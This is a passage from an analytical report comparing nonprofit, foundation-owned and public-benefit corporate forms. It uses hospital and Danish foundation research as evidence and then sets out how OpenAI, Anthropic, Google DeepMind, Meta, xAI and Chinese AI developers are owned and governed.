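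Each form changes a different part of the ordinary company. A nonprofit has no shareholders. A foundation-owned firm may have thousands, but a charitable foundation holds most of the votes. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), shareholders keep their votes, but what the directors must consider changes.

### Why trust a nonprofit?

A nonprofit may earn a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control it. The law professor Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this ban reassures buyers who can't judge what they are paying for, a problem he called contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates his argument with a donor who pays for famine relief abroad. If she gave $100 to a for-profit company, it could spend $20 on food and pass $80 to its owners, and she would probably never find out. A nonprofit's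 managers can't pay themselves the $80 as profit, so they have less reason to cheat her. Nursing care is similar, because families rarely see how the staff treat a patient at night.

The ban doesn't remove every temptation, since managers can still spend the $80 on high salaries or nicer offices. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits. It argues that Hansmann's theory is wrong to compare how much nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating, because a nonprofit manager with little to gain might also have little to lose.

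### One incentive, three kinds of hospital

In 1990 California began paying hospitals extra if they treated many poor patients. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) used the programme to compare 397 hospitals, 85 of them government-run and the rest private. A hospital qualified if patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid accounted for at least 25 per cent of its costs. The next year it received between $240 and $1,052 extra for each day of care it gave a Medicaid patient. An average hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million by attracting a few more poor patients.

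Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded about equally. Nonprofits should have responded less if their managers care less about profit because they can't keep it. Both types drew Medicaid patients away from public hospitals, whose share of these patients fell from more than 42 per cent to 29 per cent in five years. Neither sought uninsured patients, who were still unprofitable, and public hospitals' share of the uninsured rose from 38 to 48 per cent.

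Duggan also examined what hospitals did with the money. For every $100 a hospital received, its net worth rose by about $85 if it was a nonprofit and $100 if it was for-profit, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both types put most of the money into financial assets instead of buildings or equipment. If nonprofit managers had cared more about the poor, they would presumably have spent more of it on them. Public hospitals couldn't keep the extra money, because local governments cut their subsidies by about $100 for every $100 they received. That probably explains why public hospitals made so little effort to attract patients.

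This is strong evidence about how hospitals respond to new money, since all three types received the same offer at the same time. It is weaker evidence about their general priorities, because a nonprofit that saves a windfall may spend it on patients ten years later. Duggan also notes that hospitals receive fewer donations and less volunteer work than most nonprofits, so a food bank might have behaved differently.

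Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals seem to differ in which services they offer. Horwitz (2003), in *Why We Need the Independent Sector*, used eleven years of data on every urban general hospital in the United States and found large differences between the types, with nonprofits providing services in the public interest that the others did not. Horwitz made no causal claim, and founders or local needs could explain some of the gap.

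### Hospitals that became for-profit

A hospital that changes its legal form stays in the same town, so researchers can compare its care before and after the change. But hospitals often convert because they are running out of money, and their care may already have been getting worse. Similarly, *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports that nursing homes that switched from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved both before and after the switch, so the new form can't explain all of the improvement.

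*Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) tracked deaths among older patients from 1984 to 1995, including at 133 hospitals that became for-profit. Five or more years before conversion, about 25 per cent of patients died within a year of admission. One to two years after conversion, the risk was 9 percentage points higher, allowing for how ill the patients were. From the third year it was back to its earlier level, although a second analysis comparing hospitals within the same area still showed a 5-point increase.

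The 9-point estimate rests on only about 200 admissions, so the true increase could be anywhere from 2 to 17 points. But the timing is consistent with cuts to staff and wages causing the increase. The hospitals made sharp cuts around the conversion, then partly reversed them, perhaps because managers saw the results. Deaths had not been rising before the conversion. They also did not rise at the 81 hospitals that converted in the opposite direction, which suggests that the disruption of changing owners was not the cause.

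Picone and colleagues think a profit-seeking hospital will cut corners mainly where nobody is likely to notice. A death on the ward is easier to blame on the hospital than one eight months later. Consistent with this, Sloan (2002), in *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, found that conversion to for-profit status had no effect on deaths in hospital, but that more patients developed complications from pneumonia.

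Later conversions look less harmful. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit in the 2000s with 631 that did not. According to Healthcare Dive, profit margins improved by 2.2 per cent at the converting hospitals and 0.4 per cent at the others, while death rates and the proportion of poor patients did not change. Jha told the Harvard Gazette, in *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), that profit status is "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

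Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) disagree in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*. They studied 509 hospital conversions between 1991 and 2019, using state laws as an instrumental variable. Some states require the attorney general or a health agency to approve a conversion, so two similar hospitals may end up with different legal forms because one is in a stricter state. Hospitals that became for-profit spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer Medicaid patients and were less likely to employ social workers. They added intensive-care beds for surgery, which is profitable, and cut other intensive-care beds. Emergency rooms at nearby nonprofit hospitals became busier.

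The size of these effects is hard to believe, though their direction is more credible. A one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of being for-profit reduced emergency spending by an estimated $55,000 per bed, more than the roughly $40,000 that the average hospital spent. Herpfer and colleagues explain that the estimate describes hospitals whose conversion depended on the law, many of them in serious financial trouble.

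Herpfer and colleagues' results may also be compatible with Joynt's. If a hospital treats fewer patients of every kind, it will provide fewer days of care to Medicaid patients even if the poor make up the same proportion of its patients as before. Herpfer and colleagues, like Picone and colleagues, also count government hospitals as nonprofits. This makes their results harder to interpret, because government hospitals can change a lot just by becoming private. According to SIEPR's *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, admissions fell by 8.5 per cent and full-time staff by 8 per cent at public hospitals that private organisations took over.

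### Where ownership mattered and where it didn't

Duggan found that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals behaved alike, while Herpfer and colleagues found that they differed. The likely reason is that California offered both types the same money for the same patients, whereas American tax law treats them differently. A nonprofit hospital pays no federal income tax or local property tax, but to keep its federal exemption it has to provide services such as emergency care. Herpfer and colleagues found that hospitals cut these services after converting.

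In terms of the model at the start, the tax exemption works like a payment for reducing outside harm. Even a manager who did not care about poor patients would keep an emergency room open if closing it cost the hospital more in tax than it saved. Hospitals that became for-profit did not significantly increase their total profits, because they lost tax breaks, donations and grants. Herpfer and colleagues suggest that the benefits the public gets from nonprofit hospitals roughly match what it pays for them.

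For-profit and nonprofit hospitals also seem to have different aims. For-profits invested more when health-care shares were doing well, and nonprofits invested more where the number of uninsured people was growing. Converted hospitals also replaced doctors on their boards with business graduates. But competition limits how far any nonprofit can follow its own priorities. A hospital that loses profitable patients to a rival has less money to spend on unprofitable ones.

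### Foundations that own companies

Charitable foundations now control Carlsberg, which began as J.C. Jacobsen's brewery, and Novo Nordisk, which began as a small insulin maker. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* also lists the shipping company Maersk. According to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), an industrial foundation has no owners or members and can distribute profits only to charity. The founder gives up the shares permanently, so an heir's bankruptcy or an attractive offer cannot put the family's stake back on the market.

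A foundation can control a company without owning most of its shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk's capital but 77 per cent of the votes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025). Other investors supply most of the capital but can't outvote the foundation, as in a founder's dual-class company. If a safety measure reduced the value of Novo Nordisk by $100 million, the foundation would lose about $28 million that it could otherwise have spent on research and humanitarian work. A charitable owner may therefore still want the company to be very profitable.

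Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues compared Danish companies with different kinds of owners in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). Foundation-owned companies changed owners less often, replaced managers less often and had less debt. They also scored higher on an index of long-term thinking that included finance and investment. Replacing managers less often could reflect the owners' patience or their tolerance of poor managers.

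Selection is a serious problem in this comparison. A founder who leaves a company to a foundation probably valued stability already and may have run it cautiously for decades. There is also little point in creating a foundation to own a company that is about to fail. Suppose a hundred brewers start in the same year, eighty fail within twenty years, and five of the survivors give their shares to foundations. Those five will look unusually durable even if foundation ownership has no effect on survival. A fair comparison would start when the foundation took control and match each company with one of similar age, size and debt that has no foundation owner.

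Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund their research on foundation-owned companies. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a good reason to want independent studies, especially of whether these companies pollute less or treat customers better.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

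Novo Nordisk launched the obesity drug Wegovy in 2021 and became Europe's most valuable company. It then lost market share to its American rival Eli Lilly, issued several profit warnings and changed its chief executive. In October 2025, the company announced that its board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much bigger change (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The chair, vice chair and five independent directors decided to leave.

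In November the foundation used its votes to make its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, chairman of the company too. Some investors protested that he now had too much power. Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, had criticised the old board for reacting too slowly to falling sales in the United States. He said he would stay for two to three years and told investors that the foundation did not want to govern this way in future, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*.

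The episode shows that a foundation can have real control over a company. Within about four weeks, the foundation removed most of the directors shareholders had elected, without needing to persuade other investors. But it acted because the company was doing badly in the market, and an activist hedge fund with 77 per cent of the votes might have done much the same. We would learn more about a foundation's aims from a case where it made a company give up profit for the sake of patients.

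Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said she would never do what Sørensen did, according to Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*. She thinks the dispute confirmed that her foundation should move in the opposite direction, and she wants Carlsberg's board to know in advance if the foundation has any "red lines". The finance professor Kasper Meisner Nielsen warned that the affair could make international investors more wary of foundation-owned Danish companies.

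### Who invests in benefit corporations?

American law has two similar forms for companies with a social purpose, the benefit corporation and the public benefit corporation (PBC). Brakman Reiser (2026), in *A Tall Order*, explains that the benefit corporation came first and must aim at a "general public benefit". B Lab, the nonprofit that designed it, also certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards. This certification is separate from the legal form, so a company can be a PBC without anyone having checked its conduct.

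Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, have been willing to invest in PBCs. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, found that the form was gaining acceptance as an investment that could earn a reasonable return, and thought that PBC status might be a secondary factor in the funds' decisions. Funds may invest because they like these companies' products and founders, or because they don't expect the directors to sacrifice much profit. Investors who did expect such a sacrifice would normally want to pay less for the shares.

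Dorff and colleagues predicted that investment would stay concentrated in small, new companies for some time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become very large exceptions. Few PBCs are publicly traded, and those that are tend to be much smaller than either company. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gives the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems as examples. Veeva went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021.

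Comparing Veeva before and after it became a PBC can't show much, because it is a single company and its sales, managers and competitors were changing too. The three companies sell glasses, insurance and software, which do far less obvious damage than chemicals or oil, so even perfect records wouldn't show how a PBC behaves when safety is expensive. No research on PBCs compares with the hospital studies, which measured deaths, staffing and care for the poor, so we don't know whether PBCs harm outsiders less than similar ordinary companies do.

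Supporters can reply that the form at least changes what directors discuss. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards which take their duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. That is plausible for directors who already want to do so, and the law protects them if investors complain, but the form doesn't do much to change the behavior of directors who would rather not. ABC News quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

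Listing on a stock exchange could make that test harder to pass. Fisch and Solomon ask whether the benefits of PBC status can survive in a listed company, given how easily shareholders can now vote to give up that status. A founder may have chosen it with a few sympathetic investors, but after a listing anyone can buy the shares.

### Who can enforce the purpose?

A stated purpose is more likely to affect conduct if somebody can tell when the organisation neglects it and has the power to respond.

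| | Nonprofit hospital | Foundation-owned company | Listed PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce the purpose | Tax authorities and, for conversions in some states, the attorney general | The foundation's board | Shareholders with 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less |
| What they can learn | Which services the hospital provides and what they cost | The company's plans and results | What the company reports, at least every two years |
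| What they can do | Withdraw the tax exemption or block a conversion | Replace the company's directors | Sue the directors |
| Main weakness | Outsiders can't easily judge the quality of care | Nobody owns the foundation | Shareholders can vote to drop the purpose |

The hospital research offers some direct evidence that the power to block a conversion matters more than publicity. Herpfer and colleagues found fewer conversions in states where an official could veto them. Rules that required only advance notice, a public hearing or a non-binding opinion made no measurable difference, even though they also let officials see what was happening.

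The pressure is much weaker in a nonprofit hospital. *Control Without Ownership* points out that nonprofit directors earn little or nothing for the work and that a takeover bidder has no shareholders to appeal to. This protects both hospitals that treat the poor at a loss and hospitals that waste money.

A foundation is in a much stronger position, because it can question the managers closely and dismiss the whole board if their answers are unsatisfactory. But if the foundation's trustees lose interest in its mission, no owner or member can replace them, so the public depends on the founder's rules, the trustees' own values and whatever supervision the state provides.

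Shareholders in a PBC have the least reason to enforce its purpose, since they usually bear the cost of pursuing it while other people get most of the benefit. An investor who does care may also struggle to prove a breach. She can measure whether a company has made rivers cleaner, but if its chartered purpose is to benefit humanity, almost any decision could qualify. A PBC will therefore probably stick to its purpose more reliably when someone other than ordinary investors chooses the directors, as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to do.

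## Who owns and controls the leading AI developers?

Of the leading American AI developers, only Microsoft answers to ordinary shareholders. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, while a trust and seven founders share control of Anthropic. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. At all of these companies, most of the profits would go to people who have little say in how the company is run.

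The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Largest economic owners | Who elects the directors | Who can change the charter | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | Microsoft (about 27%) and the OpenAI Foundation (about 26%), as of October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | Directors appointed by the Foundation, with shareholders' approval | No, but filed confidentially in June 2026 |
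| Anthropic | PBC | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%) | A trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote for the rest | For most matters, the board and the founders together | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Investment funds; two founders own a little over a tenth | Shareholders, but the two founders have just over half the votes | The board and the two founders | Yes |
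| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Investment funds; Mark Zuckerberg (about 13%) | Shareholders, but Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | The board and Zuckerberg | Yes |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Vanguard, BlackRock and other funds | Shareholders, with one vote per share | The board and shareholders | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk (about 42%) | Shareholders, but Musk has over 80% of the votes | The board and Musk | Yes, through SpaceX since June 2026 |
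| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | Liang | Liang | No |
| Alibaba | Ordinary company | Scattered investors | Shareholders, but a group of insiders nominates most candidates | Shareholders, with 95% of votes needed to end the insiders' right | Yes |
| Zhipu | Chinese joint-stock company | Founders, venture funds and state-backed investors | Shareholders | Shareholders, by a two-thirds vote | Yes, since January 2026 |

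### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and donations could not pay for the computing power its researchers wanted. So in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled, and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later.

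By 2024 OpenAI needed far more money, and it proposed to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The Japanese investor SoftBank later agreed to a huge investment but could withhold part of it if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

OpenAI could not make this change on its own, because Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025) and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. After pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the revised plan that October.

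The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and ordinary shares replaced the capped ones. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. Later share sales have probably reduced the Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages. The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. In return, it shares in OpenAI's gains from the start and will get extra shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone.

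### What the attorneys general required

Jennings agreed not to object to the plan in return for several commitments:

- Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
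- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may not join OpenAI Group's board. He can attend its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not on OpenAI Group's board.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

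The commitment on safety decisions goes further than the PBC statute, which requires directors to balance profit against other interests. Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost $1 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. The directors of an ordinary PBC could reasonably decide that the delay was too expensive. OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to count the $1 billion as a loss to shareholders when they make a safety decision. But they may first have to decide whether choosing the release date is a safety decision, since it affects both safety and sales. They could also argue that the mission depends on the company having enough money.

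The Foundation may not be very independent of the company it oversees. The commitments allow all but two of its directors to sit on the company's board as well. Shared directors will understand the company better than outsiders would, but they will often be reviewing their own decisions. The Foundation also faces the same conflict as Novo Nordisk's foundation, because a safety measure that made OpenAI less valuable would leave the Foundation with less to spend on medical research.

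Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the court dismissed his suit because he had filed it too late, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The public therefore depends mainly on the two attorneys general to hold OpenAI to its mission.

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO. A confidential filing lets a company start the regulator's review before it publishes its accounts. Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

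### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a PBC. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and gave it the power to choose a growing number of directors.

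The listing added another layer of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of share:

- **Class A** is what the public can buy. Each share has one vote and a claim to profits.
- **Class N** has the same claim to profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google. The shares generally become Class A if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.
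- **Class T** is a single share that belongs to the trust. It lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it carries no claim to profits.
- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no claim to profits.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the founders. It has votes on a few matters only and no claim to profits. Employees lose these shares if they join a competitor, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

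The Class T and Class F shares count in different elections. The trust alone fills four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and the general vote fills the other three. Even if every holder of Class A shares voted against the founders' candidates for those three seats, the founders would win by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will rarely make a difference.

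The trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, without the founders' agreement. The founders can block a merger or any other decision that needs a general vote of shareholders. A change to the charter normally needs both board approval and a majority of shareholder votes, so giving up PBC status would require the support of the founders and at least one director chosen by the trust.

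The founders' majority doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would leave them with about 2 per cent between them. They would then personally lose less money if the company were cautious, but also if it were wasteful, as with the founder and her corporate jet.

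Anthropic prepared these extra votes to help protect its leaders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share lapses if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

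### Who can overrule the trust?

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Its members are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees own no Anthropic shares and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced Bernanke's appointment. Only Shah remains from the original five, who also included the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

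The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, but they must first notify a committee of Anthropic's board. Appointments to one of the trust's four board seats need additional approval. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they pick.

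The trust can also weaken its own influence by leaving board seats empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board in early October, before the listing, but had filled only three of its four seats. Its appointees therefore made up half of the six-person board and could not outvote the other directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

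It is less clear how much the trust can do besides choose directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block important decisions. The charter that loops examined required only that the trust be told in advance about certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trust's directors could then vote against those actions. Four votes out of seven would give them a veto, but three out of six, with a chief executive who breaks ties, would not.

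Shareholders have been able to change the trust without the trustees' consent from the beginning. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that this required a sufficiently large supermajority, and called it a failsafe because the structure was an experiment and might not work. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the required majorities would rise "as the company's technology grows more powerful". The company and groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough stakes could also enforce the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that such provisions might leave the trust with little power, but nobody outside the company could check because Anthropic had not published the agreement.

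Anthropic published the trust agreement in October 2026, as an exhibit to its prospectus. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. If so, the trust protects Anthropic's mission better against outside investors than against founders and employees acting together. One argument for this arrangement is that employees may be the first to notice if the trustees make a serious mistake. But many employees also own Anthropic shares, so they would not be neutral if the trust wanted to do something safe but expensive.

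### The November listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors in the IPO paid $83 a share, which valued the company at well over a trillion dollars. The price closed 17 per cent higher on the first day, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and fell to $88.91 on the second. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

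Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. All of these shares were Class N. Investors have thus put over $100 billion into a company they can't control. They may support its mission, but they may simply expect it to be very profitable anyway, as venture funds do when they invest in smaller PBCs.

Anthropic needs the money mainly for computing power. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, of which $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. A year's revenue at that rate, about $67 billion, would not quite cover the $70.7 billion, even if Anthropic had no other costs.

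Suppliers without votes can still influence a developer through their contracts. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of rent for its equipment. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, but the rate rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. On the full amount, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year. Rijo also reports that some of Google's funding depends on revenue targets, which could give Anthropic a reason to release a product sooner. Zinner points out that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

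Google also competes with Anthropic. Because it owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic's shares, it loses about 13 cents for every dollar of profit it takes from Anthropic. The research on common ownership suggests this might slightly weaken competition between them. That would be bad for customers, but it might be good for everyone else if it made the two companies less eager to release models before they were ready.

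### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. Google DeepMind is now part of Alphabet, which has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, which gives them just over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a larger majority of the votes at Meta through a similar share structure.

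None of these founders faces anything like Anthropic's trust. No shareholder could dismiss Zuckerberg for delaying a dangerous model or stop him from releasing it. Regulators, courts, customers and employees could still punish either choice.

Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling owner, so shareholders could replace directors who gave up a lot of profit for safety. This makes Microsoft the closest of these companies to the ordinary corporation that most of the research describes.

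Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a PBC in Nevada. It gave up that status in 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. This shows how little protection the PBC form offers when one person controls the company and no regulator has to approve the change. In 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social media company, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined business. Investors who want a share of xAI must now also invest in SpaceX's rocket business, and Musk can outvote all of them combined.

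### Chinese developers

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng founded and controls both. The fund's profits paid for DeepSeek's early research, so Liang did not have to offer outside investors voting rights, profits or a date by which they could sell their shares.

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. A group of senior insiders called the Alibaba Partnership has the right to nominate a majority of the directors. Shareholders can reject a nominee, but the partnership can then temporarily appoint someone else. Ending the nomination right would take 95 per cent of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. Anthropic also has a small group that chooses most of the board without owning most of the company, but its trustees are outsiders with no shares, while Alibaba's partners are managers who own shares.

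Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and has a more ordinary structure. For all three companies, share ownership does not fully show who has control, because the Chinese government can influence companies in which it owns no shares.

### How the need for money changed these structures

Money was a reason for most of the big changes in ownership and structure. OpenAI created its capped-profit arm in 2019 because donations were not enough, and removed the caps in 2025 because investors wanted ordinary shares. DeepMind joined Google, which could pay for its computers, and later failed to negotiate its independence. xAI became part of a much larger business that could raise money on the stock market. DeepSeek could keep a simple structure as long as Liang's hedge fund covered its costs.

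This fits the earlier chemical example, in which cautious founders lost control of their company because they had to sell more of it to raise the same amount. But founders did not always lose control when they raised money. Anthropic's founders gained votes when the company listed, because the new investors accepted shares with little or no voting power. OpenAI's attempt to please investors also gave two attorneys general the chance to demand new safety commitments.

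A developer probably has to give up more when it needs money badly. Investors competed to buy Anthropic's shares after a year of very fast growth. If the company's revenue stopped growing while its bills for computing power kept rising, it would have to ask suppliers and investors for better terms, and they could ask for some control in return. The founders and the trust's directors could refuse, but they might then have to choose between changing the company's structure and running out of money.

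## Have these structures changed what AI developers do?

OpenAI's structure let its board dismiss the chief executive in 2023 without asking investors, but employees and Microsoft got the decision reversed within days. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back new models for safety reasons. Executives announced these delays, and there is no public sign that Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation ordered them. Both companies also weakened earlier promises to pause, as did Google DeepMind and Meta, which have no trust or foundation overseeing them.

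### Five days without Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman after concluding that he was "not consistently candid", as Hinks recounts. Shareholders in an ordinary company could have voted the directors out, but nobody could do that at OpenAI because the directors chose their own successors. They also had no duty to make money for investors. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the mission demanded it, even if investors lost everything. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

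Nearly all the staff then threatened to resign. They had a lot of money at stake, because outside investors had been planning to buy some of their shares. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors began pulling out and considered valuing the company at zero. When a sale went through in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, employee shares worth $1 million at the old price were now worth about $2.8 million.

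Microsoft had no vote, but it promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, which made their threat to leave believable. It also ran the servers OpenAI relied on, and Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without them. If the directors had held firm, they might have been left running a company with no staff and no computers to run its models.

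Altman returned after five days, and all but one of the original directors eventually left. Fried and Reiter add that the researchers who cared most about safety later left too, to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. They see the same failure as at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors hurt investors and set back their own cause. But OpenAI's directors may have had good reasons to remove Altman. Former board members testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had misled them (Fortune, 2026). If he did, their mistake may have been acting before they had won over the staff.

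The reversal shows that the right to appoint and dismiss people gives a board little power when employees can take the business elsewhere. Money may not have been the employees' only motive, since many may have trusted Altman more than a board that explained very little. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also unusually hard, so a board that failed at it might still win smaller disputes. Employees who would follow Altman to Microsoft probably wouldn't resign because a committee had held back one model for a month.

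### Promises to pause

Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy* sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions promised that Anthropic would pause on its own if a model crossed certain thresholds. Krishan (2026) reports in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and will now consider such a pause only if its competitors do the same. OpenAI attached similar conditions to its own pledge, while Google DeepMind and Meta abandoned theirs.

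Four companies with very different structures therefore moved in the same direction. This is fairly strong evidence that neither a trust nor a foundation is enough to keep a safety promise in place once competitors look threatening. Only the two companies with mission guardians kept even a conditional pledge, and the condition may never be met. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, complained that the developers' calls for a joint pause had no defined trigger and nobody to judge whether it had occurred.

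There is a case for dropping the promise. If a developer stops alone, its customers can move to a less careful competitor, and a company that expects to break a promise does better to say so in advance. But Anthropic presumably knew it had competitors when it made the promise, and people who relied on that promise have less reason to rely on the next one.

### Turning down the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it insisted on assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

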